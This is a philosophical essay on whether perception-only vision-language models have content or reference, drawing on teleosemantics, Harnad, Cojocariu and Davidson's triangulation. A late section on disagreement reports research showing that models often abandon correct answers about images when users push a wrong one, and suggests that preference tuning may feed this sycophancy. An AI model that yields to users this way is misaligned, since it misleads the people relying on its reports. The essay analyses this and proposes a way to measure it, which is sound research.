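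Neander's theory gives movement the smallest role, since content depends on the perceiving part of the system. Movement still matters indirectly, because toads inherited their visual system from ancestors that snapped at prey and ate. She meant the theory only for simple perceptual states. Applied to a vision encoder, it would probably give the mug state a thin content, such as that something mug-shaped is there, which would be true even if the object were a mug-shaped pencil pot.

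Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) bases a state's content on what the system achieves. Shea defines a task function as an outcome that the system produces reliably across different circumstances, and that natural selection, learning from feedback or the system's own survival has stabilised. A state's content is the condition in the world whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system achieves that outcome. Giving correct answers about pictures can be a task function if feedback has stabilised those answers, even when the system never moves.

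So none of these theories requires a system to move to have content, though nearly all the animals in their examples move. But they do make content depend heavily on what the system's history favoured, which for a vision-language model means what its training rewarded.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions for referential grounding from this family of theories in the journal version of "The Vector Grounding Problem" (February 2026). The first, here called the information condition, is that the system's internal states must stand in the right causal and informational relations to things in the world. The second, the selection condition, is that a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information. According to their 2026 Brains Blog post, this means that evolution, learning or training must have favoured the states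 because carrying the information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that even a text-only model can meet the information condition. People who see, handle and talk about mugs write the text, so patterns in it carry information about mugs. This route is indirect, but so are the routes behind many human thoughts. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony, though they concede in the post that its complete dependence on other people makes it substantially different from the biological case.

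A perception-only model has a shorter causal route from things to its internal states than a text-only model does. A footnote in the 2023 preprint notes that images may give a model more direct access to some properties, such as shape, because a picture shares the shape of the thing it shows, while a word mostly doesn't. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also provide some evidence of how the information travels inside a network. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, they found components in small models that carry information from a scene to the word the model is about to produce.

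The selection condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate function that this prediction serves. The text alone determines whether a prediction is correct. To have states about mugs, the model needs a function whose success depends on mugs.

### Why matching captions to pictures isn't enough

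Their 2023 example of a model that fails the selection condition is CLIP, which OpenAI trained only to match images with captions. The training works on batches of image-caption pairs. Write u_i for the vector of image i and w_j for the vector of caption j. The model's probability that caption j belongs with image i is

p(j | i) = exp(u_i · w_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(u_i · w_k / τ)

The dot product u_i · w_j is larger the more the two vectors point the same way, τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best match, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. Training raises p(i | i), the probability that an image goes with its own caption, and also the probability that a caption goes with its own image.

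Suppose a picture of a mug appeared online with the caption "Monday again", and another picture in the same training batch has the caption "a red mug on a table". CLIP's training then moves the first picture's vector towards "Monday again" and away from "a red mug on a table", although only the second caption describes it. The training formula doesn't include whether a caption is true of its picture. Coelho Mollo and Millière see no obvious way for CLIP to acquire a function that involves the world, either from this training or afterwards, and they conclude that it has no referential grounding. It does have some sensorimotor grounding, since it connects words with pictures.

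This verdict is hard to reconcile with what Coelho Mollo and Millière say about Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the game of Othello. There is good evidence that Othello-GPT builds an internal record of the board, which helps it predict legal moves, and they tentatively accept that this kind of training can give a network states that are about the board. But tracking mugs also helps match pictures with captions, because captions that mention mugs usually go with pictures of mugs. So CLIP's training might have favoured a state for carrying information about mugs, just as Othello-GPT's training favoured one for carrying information about the board.

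They could answer that a game's rules determine exactly which moves are legal, while nothing similar determines which captions belong with a picture. In the 2026 post they say that the argument from prediction is most plausible in formally constrained domains, such as games. But the difference between games and captions looks like one of degree, and captions are true often enough to give the point about mugs some force. CLIP may therefore have more content than they allow. This doesn't undermine their broader claim, which is only that taking in images doesn't guarantee reference. They say in the post that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent anything beyond patterns in pixels.

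### Rewarding true answers

The learning history in this argument comes from preference tuning. In the method the 2023 preprint describes, people rank several answers to the same question according to norms that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second network to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that network. Because this process rewards truth, among other things, the model's success now depends partly on how the world is. On this argument, the model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements, so when it produces a false one, it fails at that function and misrepresents.

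A model's state can be about something without being accurate. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed predator, and their states are still about predators. Similarly, a model that reports four legs on a five-legged puma can have a state about the puma's legs. Its answer counts as a mistake only because a standard of correctness applies to it.

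In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière expected the same reasoning to cover vision-language models once developers tuned them for truthfulness, and such tuning is now a normal stage of training. If it is enough for a text-only model, it should be enough for a perception-only model, which also has a closer causal connection to the things it describes. But tuning would not give content to every state that carries information. It can favour a state for its information only if that information changes which answers are rewarded. When the text prior already gives the rewarded answer, a state that tracks the picture does not increase the reward. A model could therefore have a state about whether there is a mug in the picture and none about whether the mug overhangs the table, if almost none of its training questions depended on an overhang. A simple classifier could detect a fifth leg in the encoder's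 output while the models still answered "four", and the information about that leg may be unused in this way.

It also matters which truths the tuning rewards. Lee and colleagues, for example, rewarded their model for solving mathematics problems that it read from images. That should favour states that track what is written in the image, but it does not settle whether any state is about a solid object that was photographed.

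Graders usually see only the photograph, even when the question is about a mug. Suppose that, of 100 pictures, 97 show mugs and 3 show pencil pots that the graders mistake for mugs. A state that tracks mugs perfectly earns the reward 97 times, while one that tracks whatever graders call a mug earns it 100 times. Training would therefore slightly favour the second state, which could mean the model's "mug" is about things that look like mugs to people viewing photographs.

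A child whose parents mistake the same three pots for mugs still has a word for mugs, so a few shared errors probably don't change what a word is about. But the child can later pick up one of the pots, find holes in the bottom and correct her parents. A perception-only model depends on its teachers or on more pictures to reveal the error. So movement may not be necessary for content, but it may still provide a way to check content without relying on other people's judgements.

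The 2023 preprint describes a second way a model's states could gain content, through in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. A user might show the model three photographs of mugs labelled "cracked", "sound" and "cracked", and ask about a fourth. The examples set a standard that depends on the mugs, so the model may have states about cracks for as long as the conversation lasts. Coelho Mollo and Millière presented this more tentatively than the argument from preference tuning, partly because a function that ends with the conversation is very unlike anything in human learning.

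### A lifetime of recorded experience

In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to separate sensorimotor from referential grounding. They imagine that millions of people have had a brain implant from birth that records everything they perceive and every movement they make. Engineers cut all the recordings into clips of perhaps five seconds and train a network, the S-model, to predict each clip from the ones before it. Given a short stretch of someone's life, the S-model can continue the stream of sights, sounds and movements indefinitely, and nobody could tell the result from a real recording.

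The S-model's representation of "mug" would be connected to how mugs look, how a warm handle feels and how the hand moves to lift one, so it would have ample sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't amount to referential grounding, because the S-model would have dealt only with records of other people handling mugs, never with a mug itself, and its training would reward agreement with those records. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text or captioned images, so the S-model would probably talk better than a language model. But they regard this as a difference of degree and place text-only models, vision-language models and the S-model on one continuum.

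The S-model is a useful case because it has unlimited data about movement but has never moved. If movement matters to content only through the information it yields, the S-model lacks nothing relevant that a person has. But if movement matters because a system's own successes and failures shape its states, recordings can't replace it.

However, the example doesn't show that the S-model fails to refer. Keeping track of the mug behind a cupboard door would help the S-model predict what someone will see when she opens the cupboard. If keeping a record of the board can give Othello-GPT states about the board, keeping track of the hidden mug could give the S-model a state about the mug. The example does support the claim that connecting words to sensations isn't the same thing as referring.

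### What a body adds

Having a body doesn't guarantee reference either. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of SayCan, a Google system that combined a language model with a robot. When someone asks the robot to bring an apple, the language model breaks the request into steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", and separate software carries them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's interactions with apples gave the model's states no new function. The steps are also goals rather than statements, so they succeed when the world comes to match them, not when they describe it accurately. Even rewarding the language model for good goals would therefore have given it a standard other than truth.

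Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent moved around, looked at an unfamiliar object and received a line of text such as "This is a dax". The researchers then shuffled the positions of the objects and the agent, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it if it did. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's word "dax" refers to the virtual object, because its training depended on picking up the right one.

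The 2026 post updates the point for vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which are trained on images, language, readings of the robot's own posture and sequences of movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training has kept at least some of these systems' internal states because they help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result. Such states would have a function that involves the world without any grader judging a sentence. The current position therefore allows more robots to have states about the world than the SayCan example suggests, but only robots whose training depends on the results of their actions.

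CLIP and SayCan support the conclusion that images and bodies are not sufficient for content. The conclusion that they are not necessary rests entirely on the text-only model tuned for true answers. If that model has no content, perhaps a perception-only model with the same tuning has none either.

### Can a model borrow its connection to the world?

Soon after the preprint appeared, Harnad, who posed the original grounding problem, responded to its abstract in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), saying he had only skimmed the rest. He accepts that most words get their meaning indirectly, through other words, and cites work on dictionaries showing that about 1,000 words would be enough to define all the others. But he holds that those 1,000 need direct grounding, which for him means that the speaker can recognise and manipulate the things those words refer to. Otherwise the speaker would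 go in circles, like the learner with the Chinese-Chinese dictionary.

Harnad therefore argues instead that blind people can learn about colour from sighted people's descriptions because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience of the world to understand them. A text-only model has no such experience, so its words have meaning only for its readers.

A perception-only model meets half of Harnad's requirement. It can recognise mugs in photographs, as far as the experiments on images show, but it can't manipulate them. Harnad wrote that a language model that was also an autonomous robot would have a chance if its abilities came close to a human's, which suggests that he requires both recognition and manipulation. Yet he also wrote that it is unclear how many senses and what kind of body direct grounding requires. His argument about circular definitions doesn't show that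 manipulation is necessary, because recognising a mug in a photograph already breaks the circle.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Harnad that testimony has to start with someone's contact with the things it describes. They think that contact can be other people's, so that the model's "mug" refers to mugs because the writers of its training text had seen some. Harnad thinks it has to be the speaker's own. The two sides disagree partly because Harnad asks whether a word means anything to the model, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask only whether a state of the model is about mugs.

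Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues against the claim that the selection condition can be met in this second-hand way. The theories behind the condition became credible by explaining animals such as frogs. A frog whose fly detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so it suffers the consequences of its own errors. A text-trained model does not. Training selects its states for producing acceptable language, and raters who have their own contact with the world set the standard of acceptability. A rater compares an answer with her beliefs, but the model receives only a number. In Cojocariu's view, the model is connected to the world only through the raters.

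Cojocariu also argues that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". If the fly goes away, the frog's detector stops responding. Fires are among the distant causes of what a language model has learned about the word "fire", but the model can be in the corresponding state when no fire is present, and putting out a fire doesn't change the model. Cojocariu imagines settlers taking such a model to Mars. Life there changes how they use words, so that "outside" comes to suggest a lethal vacuum. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and will do so until someone trains it on what the settlers write.

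The Mars example can also support the view that the model's states have content. When a laboratory frog snaps at a pellet, it has a state about flies and is wrong, because its history gave the state its function. The model on Mars similarly seems to be wrong about what lies outside the door, and only something with content can be wrong. Human beliefs also commonly become false by going out of date.

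Image input weakens the point about coupling, because when a user sends a photograph or a live frame, the model's state does depend on the scene, at least for questions about which objects are present. If a model watched a video of a mug falling from a 75-centimetre table on Mars, it would receive frames in which the fall takes about 0.63 seconds, over 50% longer than on Earth. That information would come from the mug in front of the camera, without anyone having to write it down first.

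Cojocariu denies that adding a camera would help. One of his two reasons is that an accurate recording doesn't refer. A photograph of a cat is causally linked to the cat, but on his view it is only a trace, and a generated image that looks identical has no link to any cat. This shows that neither a causal link nor a resemblance is enough, as Coelho Mollo and Millière would agree. They also require a system that uses the information, which a photograph doesn't do. The mug state inside a model affects what the model goes on to produce, so the photograph is a much better comparison for the image file than for the state.

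Cojocariu's other reason is that a child learns by first building up a pattern of experience from successive encounters, each from her own position and each mattering to her, and only then attaching a word to it. Training on huge batches of images in parallel has none of these features, so he thinks it produces sensory data without the experience that would give the data meaning. Movement isn't itself one of these features. A person who sat still and watched mugs with interest for years might satisfy the requirement, while a robot that learned from thousands of simulated copies at once might not. The requirement also goes well beyond content. In Cojocariu's view, a cat tracking a mouse has a tight connection to the world without any content, so he is denying that the model has a kind of lived contact that most teleosemantic theories don't try to explain.

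His point about raters is harder to answer, and cameras don't remove it. A photograph gives the model its own causal link to the mug, but people still set the standard for whether its answers are right or wrong. One reply is that children also learn many words from correction by adults, but a child has other standards as well, since she gets burned if she is wrong about a hot mug. Whether a standard set by others is enough depends on whether content requires the system itself to have something at stake. Shea's theory counts learning from feedback as a way of stabilising an outcome, wherever the feedback comes from. Cojocariu would reply that such theories tacitly assumed a creature already in touch with its surroundings.

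### Whether content comes too cheaply, or from the wrong place

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak worried that their conditions were too permissive. Engineers tune simple controllers, like those that keep a machine at a steady speed, until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and then there is no obvious difference between such a controller and a tuned language model. One can accept the comparison and grant that the controller has content, as a fuel gauge does. But then showing that a vision-language model has content does little to show that it has beliefs.

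Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), argues that language models should be tested against theories of what makes words meaningful, rather than theories of mental content. On Gareth Evans's account of names, people who don't know the bearer of a name can still use it to refer to that person by joining the practice of those who do. Millikan held that words have functions of their own, which explain why speakers keep copying them. A model that reproduces the word "mug" can be using a word that already means mug, whatever is happening inside the model. Grindrod concludes that a model's failure to meet plausible conditions for mental content wouldn't make its outputs meaningless.

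This is a plausible account of how the words get their meaning, but it works equally well for a model that sees and one that doesn't, so it can't show whether a perception-only model believes anything. A printed "Mind the step" sign has a meaning because English does, but no state inside the sign could be a belief about the step. Even if Grindrod is right about the outputs, Coelho Mollo and Millière's question about internal states remains.

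If those states have content, it may not match any human concept. The 2026 post takes this possibility seriously because the models' training and standards of success are so unlike ours. The state that usually leads to the word "mug" might track handled objects in indoor photographs, a category English has no word for, and the difference would not show up in most pictures. People face a milder version of this uncertainty about one another, and they often resolve it by looking at the same object together and seeing how the other person responds. Donald Davidson based his answer to the question of which cause a thought is about on this kind of situation.

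## Can a model that sees but cannot move meet Davidson's triangulation requirement?

Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher, held that nobody could have a thought about anything without having communicated with somebody about things that both could perceive. In what he called triangulation, two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. A perception-only model that talks about a mug with the person holding the camera seems to be a candidate for one of the two creatures, but whether it qualifies depends on what Davidson thought triangulation was for.

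James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, traces triangulation to a long dispute between Davidson and his mentor, W. V. O. Quine, over what prompts a speaker's words. Quine favoured the stimulation of the speaker's senses, while Davidson favoured the objects themselves. Davidson's answer first appears in the last paragraph of "Rational Animals" (1982), and James observes elsewhere that readers have to assemble it from several dense passages. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, finds two arguments in them, one that triangulation picks out which cause a thought is about and another that it supplies the idea that one can be wrong.

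### Which cause a thought is about

When a child looks at a mug and says "mug", the causes of her saying it include the mug, the light, the pattern on her retina and, further back, the potter who made the mug. Teleosemantic theories choose among such causes by what selection or training favoured. Davidson looked to a second person instead, chiefly in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991) and "The Second Person" (1992). Ludwig sets out the argument in eleven steps, which come down to these:

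1. Whatever settles what a creature thinks must lie in how it interacts with its surroundings, described without any mention of thought or meaning.
2. These facts must single out the object of its thought, so one cause of its responses must have a better claim than the rest.
3. If the creature is considered alone, many causes have an equally good claim.
4. If two creatures respond alike to the same thing, and also respond to each other, the cause that their responses share has a better claim.
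5. Such a pair have thoughts only if their dealings are complex enough to count as communication.
6. So a creature can have thoughts about its surroundings only if it is, or has been, in communication with another.

Davidson also held that a creature that cannot think about its surroundings cannot think at all, so the conclusion extends to every thought.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Suppose the child's father is looking at the mug too. Different light reaches his retinas and hers, so the two chains of causes, traced back from their responses, first meet at the mug. Davidson said that "the solipsist's world can be any size" because, if the child were alone, there would be only one chain and nothing would single out any link in it as the thing she is responding to.

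Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, distinguishes two problems. The distance problem is whether the child is responding to the mug or to something nearer, such as the stimulation of her eyes. The aspect problem is whether she is responding to the mug, its colour, its shape, its handle or the material it is made of. Davidson thought that animals without language could solve the distance problem. Two lionesses hunting a gazelle watch both the gazelle and each other, and the gazelle lies where their lines of attention cross. But the lionesses have no concept of a gazelle, as opposed to something that runs or something to eat. In his view, only creatures that talk can solve the aspect problem.

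### The idea of being wrong

The second argument starts from what it takes to have a belief. In "Rational Animals", Davidson argued that every thought needs a background of beliefs, that a creature can have a belief only if it has the concept of belief, and that it can have that concept only if it has language. His example is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty. According to Davidson, the man's surprise involves both a change in what he expects and the thought that his earlier belief was false, so he must already have the idea that how things are doesn't depend on what he believes. Talking with others gives him a use for this idea, because understanding what they say often means deciding that they are mistaken.

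Davidson admitted that this shows only that language is enough for the concept of belief, and not that it is necessary. To support the second claim he offered a comparison. A man bolted to the earth could see an object and know in which direction it lay, but he could not work out how far away it was, and Davidson thought that the question of its distance would have no content for him. A man who can walk takes the direction of the object from two places. If the places are a distance b apart, and the lines of sight make angles α and β with the line joining them, the object's distance from that line is

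d = b · sin α · sin β / sin(α + β)

If two viewing points are 60 centimetres apart and the angle to a mug from each is 60 degrees, the mug is about 52 centimetres from the line between them. From a single viewing point, there is no baseline and no second angle, so the distance can't be calculated this way.

Davidson's example of a bolted-down man is the nearest he came to describing a creature that sees but cannot move. It doesn't settle whether perception-only models can triangulate, because the man's immobility is only half of a comparison. In the case of thought, language forms the baseline between two creatures, and their two views of the world are the lines of sight. Talking therefore plays the role that walking plays in the man's case. A creature that could not move could still triangulate in the sense that matters to Davidson, provided that it had somebody to talk to.

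### What Davidson asked of a machine

Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) reprints two essays on machines from 1990. The first, "Turing's Test", examines Alan Turing's proposal that a computer thinks if an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Davidson simplified the test so that the interrogator questions a single object and decides whether it thinks. He granted that fluent, well-informed answers are good evidence of thought somewhere behind them, but said the thought might be the programmer's. Someone who understood English could have connected the words with things and then given the machine only connections between words. From the typed messages alone, the interrogator cannot tell what the machine means, or whether it means anything.

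Davidson's remedy was to bring the machine into view, so that the interrogator could watch how its answers depended on objects and events they could both observe. He was asking for triangulation between the machine, the interrogator and a world they share. A text-only model fails this requirement as plainly as Turing's computer does. If a perception-only model has a live camera, the interrogator can at least move a mug and see whether the answer changes.

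Davidson did not think present responses were enough, however. He imagined a computer with sensors and a program that make it produce "That's a dog" when a dog is in range. Knowledge of dogs helped in making the computer, but he saw no reason to think that the computer itself knew anything about dogs. He compared it to a person who has met only "cogs", creatures that look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. This person is mistaken when he sees a dog and says "dog", because his word refers to the creatures he learned it from. Davidson concluded that if a computer has never experienced a dog, its word "dog" can't mean dog. He held that thought needs a history "of a particular sort", but admitted that it was unclear exactly what sort.

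Davidson was much vaguer about movement than about perception. He argued that an object too unlike a person cannot communicate with people, and that great differences in mobility, size, perception or the ability to express emotions will limit communication and thought. He also thought that thoughtfulness comes in degrees, as it does in a growing child, and that emotions can be expressed in many ways. So he required perception but treated mobility as one of several likenesses that make interpretation easier. However, the essay ends by requiring that a thinking artefact resemble a person physically "in important ways", and he may have meant more by this than he spelled out.

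The second essay, "Representation and Interpretation", supports the looser reading. Davidson considered what one could remove from a person and still have a thinker. He thought a thinker need not be born in the usual way or made of the usual materials, and he would still have counted a colleague as a thinker after learning that the colleague was made of silicon chips. Size and shape could matter, but only if they interfered with communicating beliefs, feelings and intentions. He would not remove the ability to learn. Nor would he remove history, because a thought about squid or sawdust must somehow trace back to samples of squid or sawdust.

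Davidson also thought that nothing can have just one belief. A computer that gives the time of a flight from Turin to London doesn't know the time, since it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He thought engineers could in principle add all this. Today's models answer questions about flights and weekdays sensibly, so a lack of information is no longer an obvious obstacle, though whether that information amounts to beliefs is disputed. Davidson never ruled machines out, and *Rational Animals* leaves open whether how computers come into being is all that keeps them from being rational.

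### Two views of one mug

Suppose a woman at a table holds her phone out to one side and points its camera at an object. The object's handle is in the camera's view, but from her seat she sees only a smooth round back. The model, running on the live video, calls the object a mug. She replies that it is a pencil pot. Then she moves the phone around the object while leaning over to look for herself.

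When a woman looks at a mug and points her phone's camera at it, light from the mug reaches her eyes and the camera by separate routes, so the mug is the nearest common cause of what she and the model say about it. If she looks at the phone's screen instead, the picture there is also a common cause, and a nearer one. Ludwig makes a similar point about two people who exclaim at the same moment while watching the news on television. The screen, the signal, the studio and the distant event are all common causes of what they do. If the nearest one fixed what they were talking about, they would be talking about the screen, and so would the woman and the model. If she uploads an old photograph and they discuss that, the nearest common cause is an image file.

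An interpreter can learn something by intervening. If she turns a mug that the model sees on live video, both she and the model get a different view of it. If a friend secretly replaces the video with a recording, only the model's responses change. Such tests can show that the model's answers depend on the mug by way of the picture. They don't show that its word "mug" refers to the mug rather than the picture, since every change in the mug that reaches the model also changes the picture.

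The next condition is that each responds to the other's response. Montminy (2003), in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, illustrates this with Robinson Crusoe and Friday. Both find bananas similar to one another, and Friday also finds Robinson's responses to bananas similar to one another. The woman does the same with the model, since she groups mugs together and soon notices that the model produces the word "mug" in front of them. In training, the model did something comparable with people, learning which verbal responses they give to which scenes well enough to predict them. But the people who wrote the captions were not responding to the model, so the responding went only one way.

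During the conversation the relation runs both ways, though unequally. The camera faces the mug, so the model gets her words and the direction she points the phone, but not her face or her gaze. She decides what the two of them attend to. Two people looking at something together can each check where the other is looking. Many models would do this badly even if a second camera faced her. *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports a test in which 111 models were shown photographs of people looking at objects and asked what each person was looking at. Ninety-four did no better than guessing, while the 65 people who took the same test were nearly perfect. A few of the best models beat chance, but they got worse as the scenes got harder.

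In "Three Varieties of Knowledge", Davidson described two people noting each other's reactions, which are verbal where language is involved. A spoken answer can therefore serve as the response his argument requires, and gaze isn't necessary. His requirement thus differs from a demand for language exit rules, which link language to action. A woman showing the model a mug doesn't need it to push the mug back to find out what it is responding to, but its answer must be a response to the mug. If it answered "mug" because phones pointed at tables usually show mugs, it would be responding to a pattern learned from text, and the mug would not be the shared object that triangulation requires.

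### Who is mistaken?

So far the woman and the model have only given different names to one object. To take this as a sign of error, each must recognize that the object is one thing or the other, regardless of what either of them called it, and that one of them may have had a poor view.

Davidson used a case like this, which James traces to the philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal. A stranger says "no" to "rabbit?" when a rabbit is in plain sight of the interpreter but hidden from the stranger by a tree. An interpreter who simply looked for agreement would conclude that the word didn't mean rabbit, but a sensible one would notice the tree. Davidson came to think that such exceptions introduce the idea of error, and called them "the entering wedge for correction". According to James, the triangle's main purpose was always to supply this idea, and picking out the cause was secondary.

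In the woman's case, the handle corresponds to the rabbit and the body of the mug to the tree. A good partner would work out that she can't see the handle from her chair and tell her so. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao et al., 2024) tested something close to this with more than 300 items based on real scenes and classic psychology tasks. The models did well at judging what people in pictures intended, but poorly at working out how a scene looks from another person's position, which is the skill needed to explain a disagreement by the angle of view. These tests are from 2024 and 2025, and the models of 2026 may do better.

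The model might also repeat "mug" or switch to "pencil pot" without using the new frames, or it might use them and then keep or change its answer. The mug settles the dispute only if the model uses the frames. Verheggen's account of triangulation centres on this point. Two speakers can disagree about what is in front of them and settle the matter "in a way that is not simply up to one or the other", whereas a person who has never talked with anyone has only her own judgement to go on.

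On this account, a partner who always agrees is no more useful than no partner. If the model takes back every report the woman disputes, the two of them will conclude whatever she thinks. Nobody corrects her, and the standard for the model's answers is her opinion rather than the mug. A model that never gave way would have the opposite fault, because she could not correct it.

Li and colleagues (2024), in *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?*, found that vision-language models commonly gave up correct answers about images when a user put forward a wrong one. Making a model's later layers attend more to the image reduced the problem, which suggests that the network had been giving the image too little weight relative to the user's words. Vo and colleagues gained little from asking models to double-check, so looking again may not help much. Preference tuning probably makes models more likely to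 give way, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

But giving way is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that the object can only be a mug or a pencil pot, that the woman and the model are each right nine times in ten, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the model is right and she is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1, and the reverse has the same probability, so the chances are even. If she is right 95 times in 100, then given the disagreement she is right with probability

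(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

So a model that gave up a correct answer at this point might only be giving a usually reliable witness her due. A better test is to contradict the model equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, give it a second look each time, and calculate

P(changes its answer | it was wrong) − P(changes its answer | it was right)

A model that changes 60% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones when someone disagrees scores zero, because it treats disagreement as an instruction. One that changes 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 0.7, and it is using the disagreement as a reason to check. Neither score shows that the model has the concept of error, which Davidson required. But a score near zero would give no reason to credit a model with that concept, even if it often apologized.

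### A partner without a past

A conversation usually leaves the network's parameters unchanged. Unless the developer trains on the conversation, or a separate program saves notes from it, the model is as likely as before to respond to the next disagreement in the same way. By contrast, a child whose father corrects her about a mug remembers the correction.

Verheggen quotes Davidson's view that a person's causal history must trace back "directly or indirectly" to triangular experiences. Davidson didn't hold that people lose their thoughts when they are alone, or that every word needs its own triangle. Somebody who loses the power to form new memories still has such a history, and can presumably still think about mugs. For the model, the difficulty is whether anything in its training was triangular.

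Training on captions is a poor candidate for triangulation because nobody responds to the model. Preference tuning is a better one because people judge the model's answers about photographs that both have received, and the model changes in response. But the model receives only a score. It cannot ask what was wrong or point out a detail that the judge missed, so this exchange lacks the negotiation by which Verheggen thinks speakers settle what their words are about.

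The model learned its response to dogs from very many pictures of them, so it has more history than Davidson's imaginary computer, whose makers simply built that response in. Davidson's examples don't settle whether learning from recordings is enough. He held that a thinking artefact must have learned from causal interactions with the world, and sorting through stored pictures is hardly interaction. But he also counted having corresponded with a person as a way of knowing that person, and exchanging letters is no more bodily than exchanging messages with a model. Still, correspondents respond to each other, while the dogs in the pictures never responded to anything the model did.

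### Is a second person necessary?

Many philosophers reject Davidson's argument, and the main objections affect the model in different ways.

Ludwig grants that the concept of error needs two perspectives on the same world, but he denies that they must belong to two people. In his example, a man thinks he sees someone standing on a hillside, then walks closer and two minutes later sees only a small withered tree. Given what he knows about trees and people, he can't keep both beliefs, so he has to admit that one was mistaken. Montminy gives three more examples, about a Robinson who has been alone since birth. A stick in the water looks bent to Robinson from one angle and straight from another. He expects a stone to sink in the pond as stones always have, but it bounces off the ice. He sees a distant horse that seems to have three legs, and imagines how it would look from elsewhere.

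If these objections succeed, a perception-only model doesn't need anyone to disagree with it. But most of the examples depend on action. The man on the hillside walks, and Robinson throws the stone and presumably moves to get his second view of the stick. The model can get a second view only if somebody moves the phone or sends another picture. Only the horse example requires no action, but Robinson must already be able to imagine other viewpoints, which the models that Gao and colleagues tested did badly. So if the concept of error doesn't require conversation, the model may depend more on other people, because they have to provide its other views. Video from a moving camera would help, since it can show a stick from two angles even if the model didn't choose them.

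Montminy also objects that Davidson's reasons show at most that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not that it must already have done so. He compares two occasions when Robinson sees a banana and says "banana", one just before he first meets Friday and one after they have talked. Davidson must hold that only the second utterance is about a banana. Montminy sees no reason why a past meeting alone should make this difference when everything else about the two occasions is the same.

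This comparison is less far-fetched for a model. A conversation usually leaves the parameters unchanged, so the network is the same in every detail before and after its first conversation about a mug. If thought requires having triangulated, the network could have thoughts afterwards that it lacked before, though no test could detect the difference. And if one copy of the network has had the conversation and another hasn't, it is unclear which of them has the history. Davidson could accept these results, since he held that an exact physical copy of himself, created by lightning in a swamp, would have no thoughts until it acquired a history. Still, they make the weaker requirement more attractive, under which the model's score on the disagreement test matters more than its history.

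Montminy also denies that triangulation solves the distance problem even for people. Suppose Robinson's word "banana" refers to stimulations originating from bananas, and "ripe" to stimulations originating from ripe things. Every banana stimulation comes from a banana, and every banana is disposed to produce some, so Robinson's sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances as before. Friday's arrival doesn't help, since his words can be reinterpreted in the same way, and so can the phrase "the common cause of our responses". Montminy concludes that this uncertainty does no harm, because it affects everybody and people evidently do have thoughts. Someone defending the model can give the same reply to the charge that its "mug" refers only to patterns of pixels. If nobody can rule out such a reading for a person, its availability can't by itself show that the model has no thoughts. There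 may still be other reasons to prefer the pixel reading for the model, such as what its training rewarded.

### Verheggen's defence

Verheggen replies that critics are wrong to take the two arguments separately. She gives up part of Davidson's case, since she thinks that even a solitary creature can respond to things at a distance and that the distance problem isn't a real one. She thinks the aspect problem is real, and that no number of regular responses will solve it, because any set of causes has endless features in common. Somebody must treat certain cases as the same and be able to distinguish what is the same from what merely seems so, which requires the idea of error. On her view, a solitary person can't have this idea, because she could make that distinction wherever she liked. Two speakers who argue about cases can make it, and in doing so they settle what their words mean.

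Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, agrees that combining the arguments answers some of the earlier objections. The man on the hillside is no longer a counterexample if a solitary man could not have had definite thoughts about hillsides. But Ludwig finds the combined argument circular. It assumes that something independent of a thought must determine its content. Davidson assumes this because he holds that meaning is public, so whatever fixes it must be open to an interpreter, and he extends the point from meaning to thought on the ground that thought requires language. Yet triangulation was partly meant to establish that thought requires language. Ludwig also asks whether adding a second person could help if a solitary one has no definite thoughts to begin with.

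The last question is less pressing for the woman and the model, because she already has thoughts about mugs. Davidson often had in mind a teacher and a learner, and the model would be the learner. But the woman's thoughts alone may set the standard for what counts as a mug. She can tell mugs from pencil pots, and she can judge the model's answers right or wrong by that standard, much as she would a thermometer's readings. Verheggen requires the learner to help fix the standard too. A model would be doing what such a learner does if it stuck to "mug", directed the woman's attention to the handle, and withdrew its answer when the next frame showed that the handle belonged to another cup behind the pot, and it could do all of this in words.

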